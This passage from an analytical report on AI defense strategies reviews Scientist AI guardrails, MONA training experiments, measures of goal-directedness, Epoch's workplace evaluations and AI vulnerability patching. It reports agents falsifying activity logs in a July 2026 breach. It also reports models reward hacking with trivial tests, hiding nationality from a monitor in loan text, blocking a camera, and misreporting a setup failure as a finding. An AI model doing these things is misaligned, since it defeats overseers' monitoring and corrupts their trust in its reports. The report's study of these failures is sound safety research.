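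- *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band.

The bound is

Probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>.

The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most the largest dangerous share in any band before training, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase a band's share. This holds because the dangerous share within each band after training is at most *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>, and the overall probability is an average over the bands.

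Suppose, with invented numbers, that *R*<sub>shell</sub> is one in a billion. If training can multiply this share by up to a thousand, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If training can multiply it by up to a million, the limit rises to one in a thousand, and with a factor of a billion the limit is 1, which excludes nothing.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of being dangerous might be acceptable for a single Predictor, but many organizations could train their own. If they trained 500 independently, the chance that at least one was dangerous could be as high as 1 − 0.999<sup>500</sup> ≈ 39%.

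### The assumptions that carry the weight

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either quantity in practice. The bound is therefore only as convincing as the reasons for thinking both are small.

They expect *R*<sub>shell</sub> to be small because a catastrophe would usually require many errors that all serve the same plan. In their example, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical moments for each user, so its guardrail would have to make 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01<sup>10,000</sup> = 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

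They stress that this number is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. But real errors often have a common cause. If the Predictor had wrongly learned to treat a certain kind of remark as harmless, it could make the same mistake with every user. If 1% of Predictors had this flaw, and it caused all 10,000 errors, the share would be 1%. The argument is stronger when the errors would have to be unrelated, or when other evidence would expose the flaw.

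They expect *C*<sub>bad</sub> to be small because consequence-invariant training never rewards a Predictor for causing harm. Training could still favor dangerous Predictors by accident if whatever made them dangerous also made them more accurate or easier to find.

Experiments could show that *R*<sub>shell</sub> is too large, but they could hardly show that it is small enough. Researchers might test 10,000 Predictors from one band and find none dangerous. That result would be likely whether the dangerous share was one in a billion or one in 100,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore say that certifying a Predictor would require arguments about the structure of the errors or specially designed sampling methods.

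The safety argument also assumes that the posterior itself is safe to act on. The guardrail checks answers one at a time, and small risks can accumulate. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of a catastrophe by 0.01, and the increases added up, the log-odds would rise by 10. This would multiply the odds by *e*<sup>10</sup> ≈ 22,000, turning a risk of one in a million into about 2%. Bengio and colleagues suggest a budget for the total risk, but leave the details to future work.

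They also measure danger by the posterior's own estimates. If the data contain no sign that a new technology could be a weapon, the posterior may rate it as safe, and a Predictor that gives the same rating will not count as dangerous. The design also requires that nobody has chosen the data or starting assumptions to steer the result.

The argument also doesn't cover harm from unintended errors, which could be serious when the AI is used for defense. A guardrail protecting a power grid might let an attacker in by mistakenly approving a single software update that contains a backdoor.

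### Hidden optimizers and latent knowledge

Bengio and colleagues raise several objections to their own argument. One is that training might produce an *inner optimizer*, a process inside the network that pursues a goal nobody gave it. Such a process could predict accurately as long as doing so served its goal, and then approve harmful actions.

They reply that the cause of the errors doesn't affect the bound. To cause a catastrophe, an inner optimizer would still have to produce a coordinated pattern of wrong answers about harm, and they argue that such patterns are extremely rare among Predictors with the same total error. Training would have to make these patterns common by accident, and *C*<sub>bad</sub> already allows for that.

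The reply shows where the objection belongs in the formula but does not refute it. Suppose a network can best predict ambitious people by internally running something like their planning. Training would then favor that planning because it improves accuracy, and some of it might influence the answers. People who think this will happen will expect a large *C*<sub>bad</sub>. The independence argument would not reassure them either, because an inner optimizer is a common cause that could coordinate thousands of errors.

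Another objection concerns *latent knowledge*, meaning what a network has worked out internally but may not report. The Predictor might encode that a patch is harmful and still rate it as safe. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer must state its reasons in ordinary sentences, the Predictor rates each sentence separately, and those ratings determine the final estimate. Training also penalizes explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent. A false "safe" rating would need a chain of false supporting statements, which auditors could look for.

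They concede that this solves only part of the problem, because a network may contain knowledge that it cannot express in sentences. For the rest, they again rely on coordinated errors being rare. Both replies therefore depend on the two quantities that nobody can compute.

### What a guardrail offers a defense

The Predictor could contribute to defense most directly as a guardrail on AI agents. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of an agent that proposes a software patch. The Predictor would estimate the chances that the patch repairs the flaw, interrupts an essential service or creates a new weakness, and the surrounding code would compare these estimates with preset limits.

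Lu and Bengio treat this as one layer among several, alongside restricted permissions, independent checks and monitoring. The other layers matter because an accurate forecast about one command is useless if the agent can run a different one. In the breach of July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents developed ways to make an activity record show one command when they had run another, and about 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tested this on a small scale.

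A guardrail also restrains only the agents whose operators install it. Suppose 100 developers each run an agent that has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup> ≈ 87%. If 95 of them install a perfect guardrail, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup> ≈ 10%. The remaining risk comes from the five agents without one, and careless or hostile operators are the least likely to install one. Governments could require guardrails by law, but much of the defense would then consist of finding the people who break that law.

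An operator who installs a guardrail must also keep it at least as capable as the agent it guards, a requirement Bengio and colleagues set in 2025. An agent could propose version after version of a harmful action until one got through. If the guardrail has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly approving each version, the chance that at least one of 1,000 versions gets through is about 63%. The 2025 proposal would let the guardrail think for longer about suspicious requests. The 2026 bound does not cover questions designed to fool the Predictor.

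The bound has a more basic limitation as a guarantee of protection, because it compares the risk when the Predictor answers with the risk when it stays silent. A Predictor that never answered would therefore satisfy it. If an unaligned AI has a 30% chance of seizing power when the Predictor stays silent, a safe Predictor would not raise that risk by much, but the bound does not imply that it would lower it. Kosoy's objection to an algorithm that does nothing applies here too.

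The Predictor lowers the risk only if it is accurate and someone acts on its predictions. Bengio and colleagues argue separately for its accuracy, but their argument holds only with enough data and computing power, and they do not calculate how much is enough. If the Predictor is accurate, people could use it in the many ordinary projects that might make up a defense. Engineers securing the power grid could ask it which controllers an attacker would probably target first, or how likely a repair schedule is to cause a blackout, while managing the two-year plan themselves.

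### Turning the Predictor into an agent

If the engineers could not plan well enough themselves, they could use the Predictor to plan. They would ask what a highly skilled defender would do next to secure the grid, carry out the answer, and repeat with the results added to the question. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that repeated questions of this kind turn the system into an agent, whether or not anyone intends it. The growing record in the questions would serve as the memory that the Predictor lacks.

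This loop would make long-term plans and adapt them to events, so it would meet most of Kosoy's definition of an agent even though the Predictor inside it had no goal. Scientist AI therefore does not show that a defense can work without goal-directed planning, but it might show that people can keep the goal outside the part of the system that is hardest to understand. Engineers would write the goal in their question, where they could read and change it, and a separate copy of the Predictor could check every step.

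The loop would bring back some familiar dangers. A skilled defender might gather passwords, money and authority, so an accurate prediction of that defender's actions could include doing the same. The guardrail would have to catch every step that went too far. At one step an hour, a two-year project has about 17,500 steps. If each step had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of being disastrous and getting past the guardrail, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 16%. The 2026 bound does not cover this risk, because Bengio and colleagues exclude the safety of agents built on the Predictor. They also exclude deliberate misuse.

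The researchers who proposed Scientist AI do not claim that AI without goals would be a complete defense. In 2025 they wrote that a safe agentic superintelligence "may be necessary to defend humanity against a rogue system", since treaties can reduce the danger from hostile groups but not remove it. This is a judgment about what might happen, and they offer no evidence that a defense without agents would fail. Still, their view is closer to Kosoy's than their design suggests. They would first use Scientist AI to find out whether a safe agent is possible, much as Carlsmith would use AI of intermediate capability.

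### Progress toward a working system

Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the design. It started with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Bengio said at the time that LawZero aimed to demonstrate the method so that donors, governments or AI companies would pay to train a system as large as the leading models. A defense would therefore depend on a second, much more expensive project, which would have to finish before dangerous agents became too capable for the guardrail.

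Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio had felt desperate about the risks of AI three years earlier, but was now convinced that people could build AI without hidden goals. He attributed the change to a new line of research rather than a single discovery. He warned that even a safe method could do harm in the wrong hands and would need strong governance.

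The published work remains mostly theoretical, and the 2026 paper leaves tests of its main assumptions to future work. On July 27, 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI, but the announcement included no results.

According to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026), LawZero had about 40 staff that month, and its managers had not decided what the final product would be. Their immediate goal was a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. The 2025 plan was to adapt an existing language model into an early guardrail and leave training from scratch for the long term. If LawZero follows that plan, its first guardrail may be useful, but the bound will not apply to it, because the underlying model will have learned by imitating people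 and collecting rewards.

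## Experiments on capability with and without goal-directedness

Nobody has run an experiment that compares a complete defense built on goal-directed AI with one built without it. Researchers have tested narrower questions on existing systems, such as whether a model can have an ability but fail to use it toward its goal, and what a system loses when its training doesn't reward planning ahead.

### How fully models use their abilities

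If capability and goal-directedness were the same property, a model would do as well at a large task as its separate skills allowed. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested this by having language models build towers in a simulated world of blocks. Shah was one of the co-authors. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

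GD = (actual score − random score) / (achievable score − random score).

The achievable score is what the model would get if it made full use of its skills. A GD of 1 means full use, and 0 means the model did no better than chance.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model can measure well enough to reach 17 cm but builds towers of only 16.5 cm, it achieves 1.5 cm of the 2 cm it could gain over random choice, so its goal-directedness (GD) is 1.5/2 = 0.75. A perfect builder would average 17.5 cm, but lacking the skill to reach that height does not lower the model's GD.

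The researchers tested each skill separately to find the achievable score. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error of about 10% of the block's height. One reading of a 10 cm block is typically wrong by about 1 cm, while the average of 16 readings is typically wrong by about 0.25 cm. The researchers recorded each model's errors when its only task was measuring, then simulated the towers it would have built with errors of that size.

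In other tasks, the model had to build two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these, the environment replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with 30 runs of each task.

Most models did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so, although three of its readings were above the 10 cm maximum. The two most goal-directed models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came so close to fully using their abilities that the researchers could not be sure these models fell short.

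The models' skill did not predict how they ranked on goal-directedness. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were excellent at building a specified tower, but did no better than other models when they also had to work out which tower to build. The ranking was roughly the same on every task, and it mostly matched how persistently the models rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained well below what it was capable of.

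These results show that a model can be capable without being very goal-directed, but that does little to help a defense. The low goal-directedness scores reflected carelessness rather than safety. An AI that checked each controller on a power grid once, noticed that it ought to check again and moved on would be a poor defender. People want AI without goals to put full effort into the task and have no interest in anything beyond it, and the experiment measured only the effort.

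The score also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model that skimped on measurements would get the same score whether its developers had trained it to finish quickly or it was pursuing a different goal. The models date from early 2025 or before, and all the tasks involved blocks. The researchers left out models trained to reason at length because these kept making up the environment's replies.

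### Whether anyone can measure a goal

Everitt and colleagues chose the goal themselves. A goal that nobody chose is more worrying, and researchers would have to infer it from what a system does or from what happens inside it.

Any behavior maximizes some utility function, so a useful test of goal-directedness has to exclude contrived functions. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes testing whether a system's behavior is nearly optimal for many *sparse* reward functions, which give reward in only a few situations. A robot that twitches constantly is optimal for a function that rewards every twitch, but it would seldom be close to optimal for one that rewards only reaching a particular place. Xu and Rivera tried the test in toy environments.

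*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such test can be objective. In a standard example, a mouse in a maze has the goal of eating cheese if observers can predict its moves well by assuming it is trying to reach the cheese. But suppose the maze contains a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Wandering at random then works as well as any plan for reaching the black hole, so the test cannot show whether the mouse was trying to get there.

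Goals can also be specified at different levels of detail. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its moves in one maze would be consistent with all three. If there is a second mouse, and each reacts to what it expects the other to do, observers have to model each mouse's model of the other, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well an observer's model fits a system.

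Their objection applies to the planner that helps engineers to secure a power grid. For 23 months its behavior might fit "secure the grid" and "secure the grid and keep access to it" equally well. The two goals predict different behavior only when someone tries to withdraw the access. This suggests that the lack of an objective measure is less damaging than it sounds, because the engineers only need to know whether any dangerous goal predicts the planner's behavior as well as the intended one does, not which goal is its one true goal. They can test this by withdrawing its access during a trial, but they can't stage every situation that matters, such as a real chance to seize power. The problem of the two mice is also harder to avoid, since a defender and its opponent will each be trying to anticipate the other.

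Examining a system's internal activity may reveal more than observing its behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares a language model's moves towards a target on a grid with the best possible moves, across different grid sizes and numbers of obstacles. The researchers also trained *probes*, small programs that try to read particular information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the target, and the model's moves mostly agreed with that map. When the model reasoned before moving, its internal activity came to contain less information about locations and more about the next move.

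The researchers had set the target, so they knew what to look for. A probe trained to find the target's position would not reveal that a defense system had acquired another goal.

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, proposes intervening in systems to distinguish those that only appear to have goals from those that store information about a goal and keep that goal stable. On the power grid, for example, testers might change the planner's record of its goal and watch whether its later plans follow the new record or return to the old one. The result would bear directly on Shah's claim that an assistant could take up and drop goals along with its user. The paper sets out a research program, and other researchers would still have to show that the tests work on large models.

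### Training that does not look ahead

Drexler's services and Shah's hour-long planner both depend on training that gives a system no incentive to influence anything after its own task. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", tested a way to train systems like this. Shah was the paper's senior author.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, if *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is the reward at step *i*, the system learns to choose the action that maximizes

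*r*<sub>*i*</sub> + *γr*<sub>*i*+1</sub> + *γ*²*r*<sub>*i*+2</sub> + …

Training therefore reinforces an action that earns nothing now if it leads to reward later, whether or not anyone understands why it works. MONA drops all the later terms and maximizes

*r*<sub>*i*</sub> + *a*<sub>*i*</sub>,

where *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The system can still learn to do things that pay off much later, but only if the overseer can see in advance that they will. This is a practical version of Christiano's approval-directed agent, and it resembles the suggestion in the debate about Soares's argument that reviewers could rate each hour of work toward a six-month objective.

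Farquhar and colleagues wanted to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system learns a series of actions that earns a high reward but isn't what its designers intended. They built three environments where ordinary training would produce it, and compared the two methods using the same rewards.

In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, but nobody checked whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. For a problem about recognizing prime numbers, for example, the model could test only primes, so that a program that always answers "yes" would pass. Over ten training runs, models with ordinary training earned more reward than those trained with MONA, but their code did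 much worse on thorough tests that the researchers had withheld.

In the second environment, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the rewritten text. A second model penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers invented the data so that cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always did.

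With ordinary training, the model learned to encode the nationality in its text. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an otherwise identical English teacher, who was labeled for rejection in the data, it wrote that the same figures left very little disposable income. The monitoring model had access to all of this text but penalized almost none of it. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, the model's accuracy fell sharply, which confirmed that it was using them. The models trained with MONA were about as accurate as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing it made no difference to them.

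Several designs rely on people reading an AI's plan before acting on it, and the loan result weakens that safeguard. A plan for the power grid could likewise look harmless to every reviewer and still carry a message to the system that executes it. Training on final outcomes can produce such messages even if nobody intends it and the model has no long-term goal outside the task.

The third environment was a small grid in which a simple program pushed boxes into a hole. The program earned 1 point per box and lost 0.01 per step, and the game ended once a camera detected a box going in. Suppose pushing in one box takes 10 steps, and blocking the camera with one box before pushing both in takes 30. The totals are then 0.90 and 1.70. The program learned to block the camera under ordinary training but not under MONA.

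The researchers also varied how far ahead the training looked in this environment. Looking further ahead made the program better at its task but also more likely to block the camera. When they made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the program had to look further ahead to succeed at all. Even with very inaccurate estimates, they could still find a horizon long enough for the program to do its task but too short for it to block the camera.

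### What short-sighted training costs

A system trained with MONA will almost always earn less of its training reward. In the programming and loan tasks, nothing of value was lost, since the extra reward came from cheating. The lower reward is a real loss when the reward is accurate and the best strategy is one that people would not recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37, which would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA because human experts at first thought the move was a mistake.

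How much a defense would lose therefore depends on whether it needs moves of that kind. Engineers can usually judge in advance whether replacing a controller will make the grid safer, but they may not be able to judge the best response to an opponent that plans better than they do. Researchers could use MONA to test the disagreement between Shah and Kosoy by measuring how much performance a system loses as its tasks get harder for the overseer to understand. The three environments are too simple to show this. Two of them last only two steps, and in the programming task the researchers had to tell the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for training to improve it.

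The overseer's approval must also not depend on the results of the model's actions. One version of the loan experiment based approval on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the rewritten application. The hidden messages returned, because they influenced that copy too. Consequence-invariant training in the Scientist AI design follows the same principle. Under this rule, a defender trained with MONA could not learn directly from which of its measures had stopped an attack, although its overseers could learn from this and change what they approved.

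Farquhar and colleagues prove that their method, MONA, gives a system no incentive to control later states or rewards, but the proof covers only the incentives that this training creates. The system still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its current action. A model may also bring aims from its earlier training, and a single step can do great harm if it is large enough. The researchers advise developers to make each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately, which could severely limit a very capable system. They do not recommend MONA for current models and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

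### One system plans and another acts

Researchers could also test an arrangement like Shah's planner and executor. One AI would design experiments on an open problem in AI research and draw the conclusions, while a separate coding agent ran them. The researchers would then test whether the pair did better than human experts.

That would show that a division of labor between planning and execution can work well, at least in research. Defenders could then use the same arrangement to look for better ways to detect intrusions, with engineers or a restricted program running the tests.

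It would not show that the planner had no goal. The planner would have to choose each experiment for what it might reveal about the problem, taking earlier results into account. That is goal-directed behavior by Grace's definition and by the generalization test. The coding agent would also have to pursue whatever task it received.

Kosoy could accept such a result without changing her mind, since she thinks it matters little who carries out a plan. An experiment would count against her view only if it divided the planning itself between people and AI and showed that together they did as well as an AI planning alone.

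Any test of planning in research also needs a way to measure good judgment, and researchers often disagree about which plans are good. Anthropic built TASTE, a benchmark of research judgment, from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers had picked the proposal they preferred in each pair, and Anthropic estimates that other human researchers would agree with the benchmark 77% of the time. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, reached only 60% at its highest effort, compared with about 50% for guessing. A defense against unaligned AI requires choosing both which problems deserve years of work and which experiment to run next on a defined problem. An experiment's result can correct a bad choice of experiment, but a bad choice of problem is corrected very late or not at all.

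Systems with and without autonomy have been compared on software repair. In *Agentless* (Xia et al., 2024), ordinary code follows a fixed series of steps, prompting a language model to find the faulty part of a program, suggest repairs and help test them. The model never chooses the next step. The system solved 96 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults, at an average cost of $0.70 each. No open-source agent had solved as many at the time, although the agents could choose their own steps.

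The comparison shows that autonomy can add cost without adding ability when people already know the right order of steps, as they do for much of the work on the power grid. But the agents of 2024 ran on models that developers had barely trained for long tasks. Developers have since put great effort into such training, so the result is weak evidence about current agents, and even weaker evidence about work where finding the right steps is the hard part.

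### Open-ended planning

*How close is AI to taking my job*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes a small first attempt to test models on work of that harder kind. It used three tasks from the group's own staff, chosen partly because they required long-term planning and good taste. The models failed all three.

A larger round followed in October 2026. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, six models each attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short reports and planning research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task without human help. Graders used the standards Epoch applies to its employees, so a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

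*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65%. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that required judgment. They suggested promising directions for research but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow but crammed too much information into its graph, while a human designer's version was clean and simple.

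By November, newer models had taken the lead. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that led Epoch's index of standard benchmarks.

The models worked as agents with tools and could decide how to work, so a lack of autonomy did not cause these failures. Making a capable model into an agent is therefore not enough to make it a good open-ended planner. But Epoch did not test teams in which people set the direction and models did defined tasks, so its results do not show that such teams would do better than people or models alone.

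Games show how much the type of task matters. Mantell and Stewart also report on *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game in which early choices affect the player's chances much later. In six months, the leading models went from struggling to win to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. Models can thus already carry out fairly long plans when the rules are fixed and every game has a clear result, but a defense against unaligned AI has neither fixed rules nor clear results.

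Over several years, small errors of judgment would add up. Suppose a two-year plan requires one major decision a month, a bad decision ruins the plan, and an AI decides well 95% of the time. Its chance of making all 24 decisions well is 0.95<sup>24</sup> ≈ 29%. If people reviewed each decision and caught four out of five bad ones, the chance would rise to 0.99<sup>24</sup> ≈ 79%. The benefit depends on reviewers seeing what the AI missed. Someone who knew how the pilot experiment worked could have noticed that the missing answers came from a bad setting. In a defense, the same mistake might lead an AI to report that a monitoring system had found no intruders when the system had stopped working.

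Longer plans also give an AI more chances to pursue aims that nobody requested. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that "mission creep" is common with GPT-6.2 Astra.

For now, then, people would have to do much of the open-ended planning in any defense, whichever side of the argument is right. That could change quickly. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Kosoy's claim is about AI that plans far better than people, so experiments on models that still need correction cannot settle whether planning that well would give an AI its own goals.

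## What AI systems now used for defense show

Computer security is the closest existing work to defense against hostile AI. Defenders already use AI to look for software flaws before attackers can use them, and several organizations publish detailed counts. Removing a flaw takes five steps: finding it, judging how urgent it is, writing a fix (a *patch*), approving the patch, and installing it on every affected machine. For each step, we can ask whether the AI had to act without people and whether the work slowed down there.

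### A contest that excluded people

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested full autonomy in its two-year AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems to find and patch flaws in open-source software. The rules prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), a security firm that won $3 million for second place. The contest rewarded teams for proving that a flaw existed and for patching it correctly and quickly. *SoK* (2026), a later study of the contest, reports that seven systems ran for about 143 hours without help in the final, whose results DARPA announced in August 2025.

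The organizers had hidden 70 new flaws in 54 million lines of code. By DARPA's count, the systems found 54 of them (77%) and patched 43 (61%). Another DARPA page gives 86% and 68%, which fits a total of 63 rather than 70. According to that page, the teams found 37% and patched 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. In the final, the systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and patched 11 of them, all in Java programs. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists six more flaws in C programs, with no patches.

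DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per successful task and the average time to patch a flaw at 45 minutes. A successful task could be proving a flaw or patching it, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. Computing cost $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 43 planted and 11 real flaws that the systems patched, which is still little for skilled work.

The contest shows that AI can find and patch many flaws without people. No team was allowed to use people, so the contest could not test whether autonomy was necessary. The systems also did not need a long-term aim, since each task ended with a patch. Nobody had to persuade a project's *maintainers*, the people responsible for its code, to accept the patch, or get anyone to install it.

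DARPA then offered the finalists $1.4 million in prizes for using their systems on important real-world software, and tracked how the finalists worked with the software's maintainers. The finalists had found 83 flaws by March 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

### More flaws than anyone can rank

Security organizations give each publicly reported flaw an identifier called a CVE number. In February 2026, forecasters expected about 59,000 new ones that year, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 by mid-November, over twice as many as in all of 2025, and that VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. A rival tracker had counted 97,664, according to *100.000 CVEs* (2026) on the German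 site KIberblick.

Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of these flaws, and VulnCheck says that share has been stable. If so, attackers now use about twice as many flaws, because the total has doubled. However, Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, warns against dividing one count by the other, since the number of CVEs grew partly because more organizations gained the right to issue them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026) gives a more direct measure, the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication. That number was about 200 in the first half of 2026 and had held steady while the total rose.

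If so few flaws matter to attackers, a defender gains more from choosing the right ones than from working through the whole list faster. AI has not been especially good at choosing them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) cites figures showing that Anthropic's Claude models rated 91.5% of their findings as critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

The most useful information for ranking flaws comes from people and institutions that watch what attackers do. Clubic reports that in June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA abandoned fixed deadlines for patching. It now wants organizations to start with flaws that attackers already exploit and with machines that anyone can reach over the internet. An ordinary program could apply that rule if it had an accurate list of an organization's machines.

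### Writing and approving fixes

The best public record of what happens after AI finds a flaw comes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos, its strongest model for security work, and used its own models to scan open-source projects. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for the open-source part:

| Step, as of November 2, 2026 | Findings |
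|---|---|
| Claude models proposed a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms checked it | 6,376 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |

The steps overlap, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check. Outside firms judged 94% of the findings they checked to be real.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports far fewer fixes. It cites a VulnCheck review that counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. KIberblick found that the 217 are among the 629 fixes that Anthropic counts. Anthropic's figure includes every patch that maintainers released after a report, whether or not they replied to it. It is the better measure of progress, although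 Anthropic warns that a released patch may not be widely installed.

The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls 217 fixes for 37,966 findings a "staggering failure". It notes that between early September and November, total findings rose by 11,813 but those marked as fixed rose by only 15. By Anthropic's broader count, patches rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

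Even the broader count shows a growing backlog. By May 22, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, according to figures quoted in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), a message to a security mailing list. Over the next 23 weeks, the patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but unpatched flaws tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers received about 150 reports and released about 23 patches a week. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if no more reports arrived.

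People slow the process at two points, the first of which is checking findings, which Anthropic calls "the rate limiting step". In October 2026, Anthropic began offering open-source maintainers a scanner that sends them findings no person has reviewed. Professional testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was wrong.

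Maintainers have had mixed experiences. A representative of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, told Help Net Security that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better, especially when they included a working attack that an engineer could verify immediately. The maintainer of curl, a tool for transferring data, had a worse experience. According to VulnCheck, 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic described no vulnerability, six described minor ones, and nine were awaiting a decision. For projects like curl, removing Anthropic's human check moved the work of checking reports to the maintainers.

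The second delay is in writing and approving patches. The DARPA contest showed that AI could do more of the writing, but developers have chosen to keep people in charge of approval. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's security product for companies suggests a fix for each flaw it finds, and a person has to approve the fix before anyone deploys it. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer reviews every flaw found by a machine before the company discloses it.

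Organizations that control their own code seem to fix the flaws they find much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. Mozilla could find, rank and fix flaws and release the fixes without waiting for outsiders. The public ledger leaves out most work of this kind. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026.

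Careful reporting may also help get flaws fixed. KIberblick runs a small AI-assisted search in which someone checks each flaw and attaches reproducible evidence before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The comparison with Anthropic's 12% fix rate is rough, because the projects differ and maintainers can handle a small number of reports more easily. But both searches rely on AI to find flaws, so differences in the AI's autonomy probably explain little of the gap.

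### Installing them

A patch protects a system only once it is installed. In the meantime, attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes. Mythos turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, at an estimated cost of about $2,000 each, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*.

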